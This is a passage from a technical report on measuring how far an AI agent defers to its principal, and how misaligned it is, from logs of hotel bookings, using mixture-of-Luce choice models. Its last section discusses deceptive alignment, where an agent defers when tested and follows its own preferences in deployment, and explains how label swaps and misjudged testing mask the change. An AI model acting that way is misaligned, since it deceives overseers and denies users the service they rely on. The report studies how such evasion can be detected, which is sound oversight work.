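The results above keep the hotels fixed and vary the menu. Economists who study consumers often see the same products offered at changing prices instead. Suleymanov cites a 2012 result by Fox and colleagues that sufficiently rich variation in product characteristics identifies the distribution of tastes in a mixture of logits.

Suppose the harbour hotel's price rises while the station hotel's stays the same. If one party switches hotels at around €100 and the other at around €160, the harbour hotel's share falls in two steps, and the size of each step is the weight of the party that switches there (own illustration). A single pair of hotels can then be enough if prices vary widely and both parties respond sharply to them. The label swap remains because the steps don't show which party is the principal.

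Manzini and Mariotti (2018) study a chooser who has two strict rankings, follows each with a fixed probability, and always takes the best available option according to the ranking being followed. Suleymanov describes this as a limiting case of LAM. Pairs are much more informative in this model. If the two rankings agree about a pair, one hotel gets all the bookings. Otherwise, the shares are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. One disagreement is therefore enough to identify compliance up to reflection about 1/2, and when compliance isn't 1/2, the shares also show which ranking each preference belongs to.

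But at exactly 1/2, this model can be worse than LAM. Suppose both rankings put the harbour and garden hotels above the station and airport hotels, but disagree within each pair. We can't tell from choices on any menu whether the ranking that prefers harbour to garden also prefers station to airport, because the station and airport hotels are chosen only when neither of the others is available (own argument). Under the Luce rule, every hotel on a menu is sometimes booked, and with equal weights, choices from menus of three are always enough to answer the question.

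### Finite logs

An analyst never sees choice probabilities, only frequencies in a log of some length. Tang compares how many observations two procedures need to estimate every utility to within a small relative error $\varepsilon$:

| Mixture | Menu sizes | Order of observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2 and 3 | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any known weight | $n$ and $n-1$ | $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ |

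Halving the error quadruples both numbers. Tripling the number of hotels multiplies the second number by 27, because a large menu spreads the bookings over many hotels. Both results assume that the options on a menu are comparable in popularity, and neither applies when the weight is unknown. They also leave out constants of proportionality, which can be very large if the mixture is close to one that the data can't identify.

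For a particular agent it is possible to work out actual numbers. Take agent B at half compliance, and compare the harbour and garden hotels across the three-hotel menu and the pair. Its own instability $\Delta$, the measure of how much the odds change between the menus, is 1/45. If the analyst has $N$ bookings from each menu, the delta method (which approximates the variance of a formula from its slopes) gives a standard error of

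$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta)\approx\frac{1}{45}\sqrt{\frac{562}{N}}$$

So $\Delta$ is two standard errors from zero when there are $N=4\times562=2{,}248$ bookings from each menu (own calculation, as are the other figures for finite logs below). With that many, a test at the 5% level would detect the violation only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 4,400 bookings from each menu. With 300 from each, the test would detect the violation 11% of the time, compared with a 5% false alarm rate for an agent with no violation.

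Agent B at half compliance is an easy case. For other agents working for the same principal, the next table gives the number of bookings needed from each menu to put $\Delta$ two standard errors from zero.

| Agent's own utilities | Compliance | Bookings from each menu |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,2,3)$ | 0.5 | 2,250 |
| $(1,2,3)$ | 0.9 | 21,900 |
| $(1,2,3)$ | 0.95 | 80,600 |
| $(1,2,3)$ | 0.99 | 1.9 million |
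| $(1,1.15,1)$ | 0.5 | 50,800 |

$\Delta$ is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, so at a compliance of 0.95 it is about a fifth of its size at 0.5. If the sampling variance stayed the same, the analyst would need 28 times as many bookings. The variance also rises, so the analyst needs 36 times as many.

The agent in the last row has utilities halfway between agent B's and the principal's (the geometric mean of the two, for each hotel). The reason it is so much harder to detect lies in the composite instability of the two parties' rules. Suleymanov's formula for it can be rewritten with the utility ratio used earlier, $r(S)=u(S)/v(S)$ for a menu and $r(x)=u(x)/v(x)$ for a single hotel:

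$$\Phi_{xy}(S,T\mid\rho^H,\rho^A)=\frac{v(x)\,v(y)}{u(S)\,u(T)}\,\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr)\bigl(r(T)-r(S)\bigr)$$

Both differences shrink as the agent's preferences approach the principal's, and they are zero when the agent is aligned. Halving the gap in preferences therefore cuts $\Delta$ to roughly a quarter, which multiplies the number of bookings required by roughly 16, though the exact factor in this example is 23.

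Measuring compliance takes more data than detecting a violation. Even if the analyst has laboratory data and knows the principal's choice probabilities exactly, an estimate of $\alpha$ from 2,248 bookings on each of the two menus has a standard error of 0.12. The 95% interval for agent B's compliance would run from about 0.27 to 0.73, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the agent mostly defers. Adding the other two menus would narrow the interval somewhat.

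Field data require even more observations because of sampling error. With $N$ bookings from each of the four menus in the cubic for Carla's garden hotel, each of the true roots, 2 and 4/5, has a standard error of about $36/\sqrt N$. With ten thousand bookings from each menu, the standard error would be 0.36, and the false root, 1.34, would lie within two standard errors of both true roots. The cubic proves that the log contains the answer, but it gives imprecise estimates when the frequencies are noisy. An analyst with a real log would do better to fit all eleven menus at once, for instance by maximum likelihood.

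People don't produce records this long. *Should I State or Should I Show?* gave its agent 13 of each subject's choices, and cautions that a limited number of choices typically cannot pin down a preference. A traveller whose agent made one booking a day would need twelve years to collect 2,248 bookings from each of two menus, and real menus rarely repeat. But an analyst with access to the agent can run it thousands of times on the same menu, as long as every run starts afresh from the same information about the principal. This is feasible when the agent is a language model, so what's scarce is mainly field logs and the principal's own choices.

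### Exceptions in practice

"Generically identified" means identified at almost all parameter values, so how reassuring it is depends on where the actual values come from. Zhang and colleagues believe that analysts can justifiably assume that cases like their example don't arise in practice. This seems right if they mean exact failures in ordinary logs, since an agent's compliance is unlikely to be precisely 1/2. The assumption is less safe for designed experiments, because the people who design them tend to prefer symmetry.

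Symmetry also explains why menus of up to three options can't distinguish the two mixtures from Chierichetti and colleagues, mentioned earlier. In both mixtures, every option but one has a utility of 1 for both components. An analyst who tested an agent with one distinctive hotel and several interchangeable ones would nearly recreate this case. A menu of four does distinguish the mixtures, but the distinctive option is chosen 40.4% of the time under one and 38.1% under the other, so it takes about 1,700 choices for the difference to equal two standard errors (own calculation).

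A developer who trains an agent to serve its users also pushes the agent's parameters towards full compliance or perfect alignment, where the theorems no longer identify the agent's own preferences. The better the training works, the more data the analyst needs to identify those preferences, as the table of bookings shows. For the same reason, a log of ordinary length with no detectable violation of IIA is very weak evidence that an agent is fully compliant or aligned.

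An analyst can't easily tell from the theory alone whether a given agent is near an exception. Tang shows that for a known weight the exceptions all lie where a certain polynomial in the utilities equals zero. One version of that polynomial has more than 400,000 terms, too many for anyone to see from it what the exceptions look like, although it is fairly easy to evaluate for particular utilities. Simulation is a more practical check. The analyst fits the model to the real log, generates artificial logs of the same length from the fitted values, and refits the model to each one. If the recovered utilities vary widely, either the log is too short or the agent is close to an exception, and in both cases the analyst shouldn't rely on the original estimate.

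## Measuring how similar two recovered preferences are

Suppose the log is long enough for the analyst to have recovered both utilities, such as $u=(1,2,4,5)$ and $v=(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$ from Carla's log. Almost no real agent's utility will be an exact multiple of its principal's, and LAM does not measure how far an agent's utility is from being one. Suleymanov claims that field data are enough to recover the degree of misalignment but does not define that degree. In the three-hotel example, the evidence for "a high degree of misalignment" is that the two rankings are opposite, which uses only the order of the hotels.

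### Five candidates

Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings. Take every pair of the $n$ options, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both parties rank the same way and $D$ the number they rank in opposite ways. Then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

A second measure compares choice probabilities. Let $q(S)$ be the share of choices in which the menu is $S$:

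$$d(u,v)=\sum_S q(S)\;\frac12\sum_{x\in S}\left|\frac{u(x)}{u(S)}-\frac{v(x)}{v(S)}\right|$$

This is the share of bookings that would have to move to another hotel to turn one party's choice frequencies into the other's.

The analyst can also compute the ordinary correlation $r$ between $\ln u(x)$ and $\ln v(x)$ across the options. Logarithms are natural because the logit form of the Luce rule makes choice probabilities proportional to $e^{U(x)}$, so $U=\ln u$ is what economists usually call utility.

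Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study several people who each delegate to a machine, and they measure the alignment between one person and her machine by a normalised distance. Subtract from each utility function its average, divide by its length, and call the results $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$. Then

$$A=1-\tfrac12\,\lVert\tilde U-\tilde V\rVert$$

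is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. With ordinary Euclidean length, $A=1-\tfrac12\sqrt{2-2r}$, so it ranks agents exactly as the correlation does. The choice of length matters, though. If the analyst uses the largest single gap instead, $(1,1,-1)$ is as far from $(-1,0,1)$ as the true opposite $(1,0,-1)$ is.

Adding a constant to Luce utilities changes the choice probabilities, unlike adding one to the utilities that Sourbut and colleagues assume, which describe choices between lotteries. For example, a chooser with Luce utilities $(1,2,3)$ picks the last hotel 50% of the time, and one with $(11,12,13)$ picks it 36% of the time. The correlation and $A$ below therefore use the logs of the Luce utilities. Subtracting the average log multiplies all the Luce utilities by a common factor, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

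The last candidate is what the principal loses when the agent chooses for her. If $w(x)$ is what option $x$ is worth to her, her average loss compared with choosing for herself is

$$L=(1-\alpha)\sum_S q(S)\sum_{x\in S}\left(\frac{u(x)}{u(S)}-\frac{v(x)}{v(S)}\right)w(x)$$

LAM does not supply $w$, so the table uses $w=\ln u$. This treats the principal's variability as mistakes and measures worth in units of her own choice noise. The table also uses a compliance of 0 and equal weights for all menus of two or more options. All figures for these pairs are this report's own calculations.

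| Measure | Carla's log: $(1,2,4,5)$ and $(1,\frac45,\frac25,\frac15)$ | Steadier agent: $(1,2,4)$ and $(1,4,16)$ | One disputed hotel: $(1,2,4,8)$ and $(1,2,4,\frac12)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's $\tau$ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choice distance $d$ | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Log correlation $r$ | −0.93 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Normalised alignment $A$ | 0.02 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Principal's loss $L$ | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.44 |

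### Opposite rankings

Carla's agent ranks the four hotels in the reverse of her order, so $\tau$ is −1, but it is not adversarial in LAM's sense. At half compliance it would pick the garden hotel over the harbour hotel 56% of the time, whereas an adversarial agent would pick each one half the time.

Kendall's tau can't capture this difference, or even much larger ones. An agent with utilities $(1,0.99,0.98,0.97)$ also gets −1, although it is nearly indifferent between the options. On the full menu, its choices differ from Carla's in about a quarter of bookings, compared with half for her actual agent.

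The correlation of −0.93 puts her agent near, but not at, the adversarial extreme, and this result depends on taking logs. Her agent's utilities happen to equal $(6-u)/5$, so an analyst who put the Luce utilities directly into the normalised measure would get an alignment of exactly 0 for her agent and 0.02 for the truly adversarial agent. The two scores swap when the analyst uses logs. For Luce choosers, the log version agrees with LAM's definition, not the raw one.

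### Strong preferences or steady choices

The second pair has the same ranking, and $v$ is $u$ squared. The principal picks her favourite, the station hotel, from the full menu 57% of the time, and the agent picks it 76% of the time. Since $(1,4,16)$ is not a multiple of $(1,2,4)$, this agent is misaligned under LAM.

The verdict is odd because a Luce utility combines two things. Write it as

$$u(x)=e^{\mu U(x)}$$

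where $U$ is how much the chooser values an option and $\mu$ is larger when her choices are less noisy. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, explain that choices identify only the product of the two, so a difference between two people's estimates may come from their tastes, their noise or both. The agent with utilities $(1,4,16)$ may care twice as much about the same differences between hotels, or it may care exactly as much as the principal and choose with half the noise. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that the scale still exists even though the data can't identify it.

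Noise here includes anything the analyst leaves out of the model. Hess and Train (2017) point out that people whose choices depend heavily on omitted factors get small coefficients on the included ones. If the principal's choice of hotel depends partly on who is travelling with her, and the records don't show this, her estimated coefficients will be smaller than the agent's even if she cares just as much about the hotels.

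Developers set part of the noise in a language model's choices through temperature, a parameter that controls how randomly the model samples its output. If the model names its hotel in a single sampled token, halving the temperature squares its Luce utilities. If an agent always defers to the principal and reproduces her choice frequencies exactly, and developers then halve its temperature, its choice frequencies will differ from hers but still satisfy IIA. Under the laboratory theorem, the analyst must then conclude that the agent is misaligned and has a compliance of 0 (own inference), even though the only change is that it picks her favourites more consistently.

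Measures based on the correlation of log utilities avoid this mistake because they ignore scale, but they can also overstate similarity. An agent with utilities $(1,1.01,1.02)$ has a correlation of almost 1 with this principal, yet it picks her favourite from the full menu only 34% of the time. It may share her tastes and choose very noisily, or it may hardly care which hotel it books. With only two hotels, the correlation can't measure the degree of similarity, since it is always 1 or −1 unless someone is indifferent.

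*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) notes that the analyst can estimate the noise separately by fixing the scale of the utility function, but that the noise then has a meaning only relative to that scale. If the analyst sets the gap between the best and worst hotel to 1 for both parties, the agent comes out half as noisy as the principal, because the analyst has assumed that both care equally about that gap. Guessing the noise level is also risky. In simulations, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) fixed it at wrong values of 1 and 100 and found that the errors in the recovered utilities were highly sensitive to the value used. Response times may help with the principal, since *Time will tell* (2018) shows that they carry information about the distribution of utility that choices alone don't reveal.

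When the hotels' prices vary, a more practical solution is to compare how much the principal and the agent would pay for each feature. Suppose the principal's log utility rises by 0.9 for a quiet room and falls by 0.03 for each extra euro, while the agent's figures are 1.8 and 0.06. Both would pay €30 for a quiet room. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (Hess, 2026) shows that a factor multiplying all of a person's sensitivities cancels from every such valuation, so valuations in euros reflect tastes regardless of how noisy each person's choices are. Two people with the same valuations can still have different choice probabilities.

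The price coefficient also gives the missing $w$. At 0.03 per euro, one unit of log utility is worth about €33, so a loss of 0.52 comes to about €17 per booking.

The steadier agent's loss of −0.14 is a gain because the table treats the principal's variability as mistakes. Suppose instead that her wishes change from day to day and only she knows them. By the standard logit formula, choosing for herself from the full menu is then worth $\ln 7=1.95$ to her on average, leaving out a constant that is the same for everyone. The steadier agent gets her 1.19, and an exact copy of her choice frequencies gets her 0.99. The steadier agent still beats the copy, but delegating to it now leaves her 0.76 worse off than choosing for herself.

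Sourbut and colleagues separate the similarity of preferences from the ability to satisfy them, so they would describe the steadier agent as perfectly aligned with the principal and more capable. They measure capability by where the utility a chooser achieves falls between the worst attainable (0%) and the best (100%). On the full menu, the principal scores 71% and the agent 86%.

They also bound what a principal can lose. For one principal and one agent, the bound is

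$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{\hat m}{m}\,G+4K\,\hat m\,(1-A)$$

Here $\hat m$ and $m$ are the lengths of her utility and the agent's before normalisation, $G$ is what the agent would gain if she got her best option, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the measure of length. The loss is measured from her best option. Bounding it therefore requires both the alignment and $\hat m$, the strength of her preferences, which normalisation discards. The bound can also be very loose. For Carla's pair on the full menu, with compliance at 0 and $K=1$, it is 3.7, although the gap between her best and worst hotels is 1.6.

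### Options that rarely come up

Kendall's tau counts every reversal equally, but Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, object that some reversals hardly affect choice. Suppose someone ranks five options and always picks the best one available. Swapping her top two changes her choice in the eight menus that contain both, while swapping her bottom two changes it only in the menu made up of just those two. Nishimura and Ok's measure counts the options in each menu that are best under one ranking but not the other, then adds up these counts over all menus. This gives 16 for the first swap and 2 for the second.

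Something similar happens with Luce choosers whose utilities are $(16,8,4,2,1)$. Swapping the top two utilities or the bottom two gives the same $\tau$ of 0.8 and the same log correlation of 0.9. On the full menu, though, the top swap moves 26% of bookings and the bottom swap moves 3%.

In the last pair in the table, the principal and the agent agree exactly about the harbour, garden and station hotels, but she likes the airport hotel best and the agent likes it least. With equal weight on every menu, the choice distance is 0.34. If the airport hotel is available in only 1% of choices, spread evenly over the menus that contain it, the distance falls to 0.005 and the loss is 0.007.

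Which figure an analyst should report depends on the question. For the principal's routine bookings, 0.005 is accurate. But it would offer little reassurance if the airport hotel comes up only when a cancelled flight has stranded her, since a bad choice may then harm her far more than usual. Weighting menus by frequency also makes the score depend on which menus the agent faced, so the same agent could score better after a year with few cancelled flights.

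The correlation and the normalised distance have the same problem if the analyst weights the options. Giving the airport hotel a weight of 1% and the others 33% each raises the correlation from −0.20 to 0.89. Sourbut and colleagues argue that what happens in a game doesn't change how far the players' preferences agree, and they generally give every outcome some weight. This guarantees that only identical preferences get a perfect score, but it doesn't determine how much weight a rare outcome should have.

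### What field data can deliver

The agent's choices alone fix the two utilities up to rescaling and a label swap. A measure $f$ is therefore recoverable from field data when it takes the same value for every set of parameters that the data leave open:

$$f(u,v,\alpha)=f(\lambda u,\lambda' v,\alpha)=f(v,u,1-\alpha)\quad\text{for all }\lambda,\lambda'>0$$

The first four candidates don't change when $u$ and $v$ are rescaled or exchanged. Rescaling doesn't affect a ranking, it cancels in the Luce fractions, and it adds a constant to the logs, which is removed by subtracting the average. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ doesn't change the count of reversals, the absolute differences, the correlation or the length of $\tilde U-\tilde V$. So Suleymanov's claim about the degree of misalignment is correct for any of these measures, generically and when the choices violate IIA.

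The claim fails for questions about how well the agent serves the principal, such as how often it picks her favourite from the full menu. In Carla's log, the agent picks the airport hotel 1/3 of the time and the harbour hotel 1/6 of the time. If the principal's utility is $(1,2,4,5)$, her favourite is the airport hotel and the answer is 1/3. If it is $(1,4/5,2/5,1/5)$, as it is for Ruth, her favourite is the harbour hotel, which her agent books least, and the answer is 1/6.

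The principal's loss fails as a measure of similarity for the same reason. Carla's and Ruth's utilities are mirror images, so either of them would lose 0.52 per booking to an agent that never deferred. But Carla's agent defers three quarters of the time and Ruth's only one quarter, so Carla actually loses 0.13 and Ruth 0.39. For the pair $(1,2,4)$ and $(1,4,16)$, even the sign of the loss depends on which utility is the principal's. At zero compliance, a principal with the first utility gains 0.14 from an agent with the second, while a principal with the second loses 0.29 to an agent with the first.

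Some of these questions can still be answered because the two utilities agree on the relevant point. Both $(1,2,4)$ and $(1,4,16)$ rank the station hotel first, so the analyst can tell how often the agent picks the principal's favourite without knowing which utility is the principal's. At half compliance, the agent picks it two thirds of the time.

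## When the agent's choices do not fit the model

All these similarity measures assume that the recovered utilities describe preferences. That holds only if the agent chooses as LAM assumes, following either the principal's Luce rule or its own, with a fixed probability for each and without mistakes. Real agents will break some of these assumptions. The analyst learns that the model is wrong if the records then violate one of the five axioms, but sometimes they pass every test and the analyst reports preferences that the agent doesn't have.

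### Mistakes that look like preferences

Suppose an agent books as the principal would 90% of the time and otherwise picks a hotel at random. If the menu $S$ has $|S|$ hotels, it chooses hotel $x$ with probability

$$0.9\,\frac{u(x)}{u(S)}+0.1\,\frac{1}{|S|}$$

A Luce chooser who gives every hotel the same utility also picks each one with probability $1/|S|$. LAM therefore predicts exactly the agent's record when compliance is 0.9 and $v$ is constant (own derivation, as are the other worked examples below).

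An agent that shares the principal's preferences exactly, but picks at random one time in ten, could have produced these records at any level of compliance. The records satisfy all five axioms, however long the log, so the analyst concludes that the agent is misaligned, defers 90% of the time and has no preference between hotels when it acts for itself. Misalignment was the only conclusion about preferences that the data could prove, and the proof assumes that the agent never makes random mistakes.

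If the noise comes from a higher sampling temperature instead, the analyst infers a compliance of 0 for an agent that always defers, as in the earlier case of a halved temperature.

Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, measured how often two small OpenAI models choose wrongly when the prompt states the user's preferences. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano each completed the same 1,440 tasks, framed as choices of travel, cloud plans or workflow software. Each task listed four options in random order and gave numerical weights for their attributes, with a penalty for an option's weakest attribute. Mini chose the best option in 73.2% of tasks and Nano in 55.7%. In a follow-up, each model correctly named the largest weight in all 1,200 requests, although these requests repeated only 12 prompts and left out the options. The models could apparently identify the user's priorities but failed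 to act on them in many tasks.

Mini's and Nano's misses weren't all random. By Gupta's measure of lost utility, which runs from 0 to 1, the average miss lost about 0.07 for Mini and 0.13 for Nano (own calculation), whereas uniformly random misses on the same tasks would have lost about the same for both models. With four options, a random pick is right a quarter of the time, so an analyst who attributed every miss to random picking would infer a compliance of 0.64 for Mini and 0.41 for Nano, which makes Nano look mostly disobedient. The experiment doesn't show why the models missed, and it can't rule out that some of their own preferences contributed.

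Language models also often favour an option because of its position in a list. Suppose an agent follows the principal 90% of the time and otherwise takes the first hotel listed. If the analyst shuffles the list every time, each hotel comes first equally often, and the record is the same as if the agent picked at random the other 10% of the time.

If the list is always alphabetical, the remaining tenth of choices go to the garden hotel whenever it is on offer, and otherwise to the harbour hotel. The formula still gives a compliance of 0.9. Subtracting the principal's contribution leaves what looks like an agent that always prefers garden to harbour and harbour to station. Strictly, this breaks the axiom of bounded divergence, because LAM requires the agent's own rule to choose every hotel sometimes, but we cannot tell "never" from "very rarely" using a finite log. This strong preference is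 spurious, and so is the indifference that appears if the list is shuffled instead.

The analyst can catch the habit by recording the order as well as shuffling it. When the choice is between the harbour and station hotels, this agent books the harbour hotel 77.5% of the time if it comes first and 67.5% if it comes second. An agent that is really indifferent when it acts for itself books it 72.5% of the time in both cases. Gupta gives an extreme example of why the log should include such conditions. In one of two equally common test conditions, each action reveals the user's type, and in the other it reveals the type with the labels swapped. Every action is therefore fully informative if the log records the condition, and uninformative if it doesn't.

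### Near-duplicate options

As in the earlier example of the twin hotels, a chooser can violate IIA without making mistakes or having two sets of preferences. In the standard version of that example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. When the city adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, she still drives half the time and splits her bus trips evenly between red and blue, so her odds of driving against taking the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

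Suppose an agent shares these preferences perfectly and an analyst has only the log of its choices. Under LAM, any violation of IIA means that the agent is misaligned and partly compliant. For example, if the buses differ slightly, adding the blue one might lower the car's share from 50% to 44%, while the agent still splits every pair evenly. LAM reproduces these choices with two utility functions, $(10,1,1)$ and $(1,10,10)$ for the car and the two buses, each with a weight of one half. The second is the inverse of the first, so the analyst would report an adversarial agent at half compliance.

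When the buses are exact duplicates and the car's share stays at 50% after the second bus is added, no LAM fits perfectly, because under the Luce rule a new option lowers the share of every other option. But utilities of $(100,1,1)$ and $(1,100,100)$ give the car a share of 49.3%, and more extreme utilities bring it arbitrarily close to 50%, so a longer log won't settle whether the choices came from a LAM.

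Laboratory data help if the principal is a person, because her own choices will violate IIA in the same way and the second axiom fails. Suleymanov notes that the Luce assumption does little harm when the analyst generates the principal's choices artificially. It does do harm when the menu contains near-duplicates. An artificial principal with equal utilities picks the car a third of the time from the full menu, while an agent that treats the buses as one option picks it half the time. The two agree on every pair. The formula then gives a compliance of 1, which is impossible under LAM when the records differ, so the choices violate the axiom of bounded instability and the model is rejected.

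Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, address the Luce model's difficulties by defining preferences over the attributes of options rather than the options themselves. The commuter then has one stable preference over cars and buses, and the colour of the bus doesn't affect it. They prove that this "attribute rule" covers essentially the same behaviour as random utility maximisation, in which a chooser picks the option with the highest utility and the utilities vary at random.

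That result counts against inferring two parties from a violation of IIA. A mixture of two Luce rules is a case of random utility maximisation, so one chooser with a preference over attributes could produce essentially the same record. The analyst needs some other reason to think that two sets of preferences are involved. There is an obvious reason when an agent works for a user, but it comes from knowing how the agent was set up, not from its choices. It is also sensible to merge near-duplicate options, such as two listings of the same room on different booking sites, before the analysis.

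### A third party

LAM includes only two sets of preferences, the principal's and the agent's. A booking platform may have interests too, such as earning a higher commission on some hotels. If an agent shares its principal's preferences but follows the platform's one time in five, the records fit LAM perfectly, so the analyst finds a compliance of 0.8 and mistakes the platform's preferences for the agent's. The principal loses the same amount either way, but the remedies differ, since retraining the agent won't help if the problem is the commission.

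The platform can also influence the agent by how it presents the options. Suppose a "recommended" badge always appears with the station hotel and triples the weight that the agent gives it. An agent that always tries to follow the principal then behaves as if her utilities were $(1,2/3,1)$ instead of $(1,2/3,1/3)$. Its choices satisfy IIA and differ from hers, so under LAM its compliance is 0, the same as for an agent that never tries to follow her. Checking the axioms would not reveal the problem, because the choices violate none of them.

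When the agent's own preferences, the principal's and the platform's all differ, the agent's choices usually violate the model's axioms. After subtracting the principal's contribution, the analyst expects a single Luce rule but finds a mixture of two, which violates IIA. Different comparisons then imply different levels of compliance.

Chambers and colleagues extend their model of social influence to any number of people and show how to recover each person's influence on every other. The analyst must observe everyone's choices, and no person's choices can be a weighted average of the others'. A platform that never chooses a hotel for itself has no choices of its own to observe. Chambers and colleagues also leave aside whether an unobserved person's influence could explain a given set of choices. They compare this problem to a result in consumer theory that any behaviour fits the theory if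 some goods are unobservable.

An analyst who kept adding hidden parties to LAM would face much the same problem. With four hotels, the agent's log has 17 free numbers. A model with two parties has seven parameters, one with three has 11, one with four has 15, and one with five has 19, which exceeds the 17 free numbers (own count). Suleymanov cites a classical result that mixtures of logits can approximate any choice behaviour that comes from random utility maximisation. So a third party is worth adding when there is independent evidence of one, such as a commission schedule. Adding one only because two parties fit badly makes a good fit easier to achieve and therefore less informative.

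### Compliance that varies from menu to menu

An agent might defer more on small menus than on long ones, or more when less money is at stake. The influence model of Chambers and colleagues has this kind of variation built in. If the influence runs only one way, the probability that a person's choice follows the other person is

$$\frac{a}{w(S)+a}$$

where $a$ is the strength of the influence and $w(S)$ is the sum of her own weights for the options on the menu, scaled so that her weights for all options sum to 1.

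Compliance also varies between menus for the agent described earlier, which copies past bookings 90% of the time and starts again when it picks a hotel that isn't available. In Ye's model, the effective level of compliance depends on the *feasible share*, the fraction of the influencer's choices that the follower could also make. If the principal has booked harbour, garden and station hotels in the ratio 3:2:1, this share is 1 on the full menu but a half when only garden and station hotels are available, so the agent follows her less often when choosing from the smaller menu.

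The analyst can also apply Suleymanov's formula to these agents. The table gives the compliance implied by each comparison of choices from the full menu with choices from the pair. The agents in the last three rows have $v=(1,2,3)$, and the platform's utilities are $(1,10,1)$.

| What the agent does | Harbour and garden | Garden and station | Harbour and station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the principal 90% of the time, picks at random otherwise | 0.9 | 0.9 | no answer |
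| Follows the principal 90% of the time, takes the first hotel in the alphabet otherwise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Follows the principal 60% of the time, itself 20% and the platform 20% | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Defers 90% of the time on pairs and 50% on the full menu | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Copies past bookings and starts again if the hotel is missing | 0.92 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The axiom of proportionality requires the answers within a row to agree. With exact choice probabilities, the agents that make mistakes satisfy it and the other three violate it, so testing this axiom detects the third party and the varying compliance but not the mistakes.

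The fourth row is the most worrying in practice. Its estimates are all close to 1, ranging from 0.95 to 1.1, although the agent ignores the principal half the time on the full menu. For agent B at half compliance, 2,248 bookings from each menu gave an estimate with a standard error of 0.12. With errors of that size, an analyst could easily dismiss the spread in the fourth row as noise and report full compliance.

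Allowing a separate compliance for every menu would avoid this mistake, but it would make the model harder to test. With three hotels, the agent's record has five free numbers, while its utilities and four levels of compliance make six unknowns. With four hotels there are 17 numbers and 14 unknowns, so some tests are still possible. It is better to vary the principal, as described earlier. Comparing two principals takes only one menu, so the analyst can estimate compliance on each menu separately and see whether it changes.

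Some agents may move away from the principal's choices instead of towards them. Chambers and colleagues allow for such negative influence in slides on their model, giving the example of people who pick fashions to set themselves apart from a group. Suppose an agent with $v=(1,2,3)$ does this. Left alone, it would book the harbour hotel over the station hotel 25% of the time, but it lowers this to 15% because the principal likes the harbour hotel. Suleymanov's formula gives a compliance of −0.2. This violates the axioms, which require a value between 0 and 1, but the value is still accurate, since the agent's choices lie 20% further from the principal's than its own preferences would put them.

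### When the agent influences the principal

The agent can also influence the principal. A user whose agent keeps booking the garden hotel may come to like it, and her own choices will then partly reflect the agent's.

Suleymanov reports that Chambers and colleagues, in the published version of *Behavioral Influence*, consider fixed, menu-independent weights as an alternative and note that unique identification is not guaranteed. With fixed weights, each person's choices are an average of her own Luce rule and the other person's observed choices. LAM is the case in which only one of the two is influenced, and Suleymanov's first theorem shows that identification is unique in that case whenever the two records differ.

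The algebra shows what changes when both are influenced. Subtract $\alpha$ times the principal's record from the agent's. What is left must satisfy IIA, so

$$\Delta(\rho^{AI})-\alpha\,\Phi(\rho^{AI},\rho^{H})+\alpha^2\,\Delta(\rho^{H})=0$$

If the principal follows a Luce rule, the last term is zero and the equation reduces to Suleymanov's ratio. If instead she follows the agent with probability $\beta$, the equation is quadratic with roots $\alpha$ and $1/\beta$, and $1/\beta$ is greater than 1 whenever $\beta$ is below 1. So with two parties and weights between 0 and 1, the analyst can still recover compliance if the records differ (own derivation). If weights can fall outside this range, as with contrarian agents, $1/\beta$ may also be a valid solution.

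An analyst who uses Suleymanov's ratio anyway gets $\alpha/(1+\alpha\beta)$. When each party follows the other half the time, this is 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the agent looks less compliant than it is. The analyst can detect this problem by testing the principal's choices for IIA, because those choices are now a mixture too.

People also take time to adjust. Chambers and colleagues prove that in their model, two people who keep responding to each other's latest choices eventually settle into a stable pattern, wherever they started. Their slides show that the same identification strategy also works during the adjustment, if the analyst compares each person's choices with the other's choices from the period before.

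### Agents that behave differently when tested

An agent that can tell when someone is testing it might defer to the principal in the laboratory and follow its own preferences at work. Suleymanov calls this deceptive alignment, after a 2024 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues, and suggests measuring it by comparing the compliance recovered from the agent's choices in the two settings.

The label swap complicates the comparison between laboratory and field. Suppose compliance is 0.9 in the laboratory, and the field log is consistent with either 0.9 or 0.1. The analyst then can't tell from the log whether the agent behaves the same way in both settings, which is the most reassuring answer, or almost stops deferring once the test is over, which is the least reassuring.

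Laboratory data can often settle which is right (own inference). If the same principal appears in both settings and her tastes haven't changed, the analyst already knows her utility and can look for it in the field log. If the principals differ, the analyst can look for the agent's utility instead, provided that the laboratory data revealed it. The data won't have revealed it if the agent copied its laboratory principals perfectly, so the swap remains a problem when such an agent serves field users whose utilities the analyst doesn't know. A developer testing a new model on a panel of volunteers could easily be in this position.

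Even with the right labels, the comparison understates the change in deference if the agent sometimes misjudges whether it is being tested. Suppose it always defers when it believes it is being tested and defers half the time otherwise. It recognises 80% of laboratory tasks as tests and mistakes 10% of real bookings for tests. It then defers 90% of the time in the laboratory and 55% in the field. The difference is 35 percentage points, although believing it is being tested raises the agent's deference by 50 points. If the agent were equally likely to believe it was being tested in both settings, the difference would be zero.

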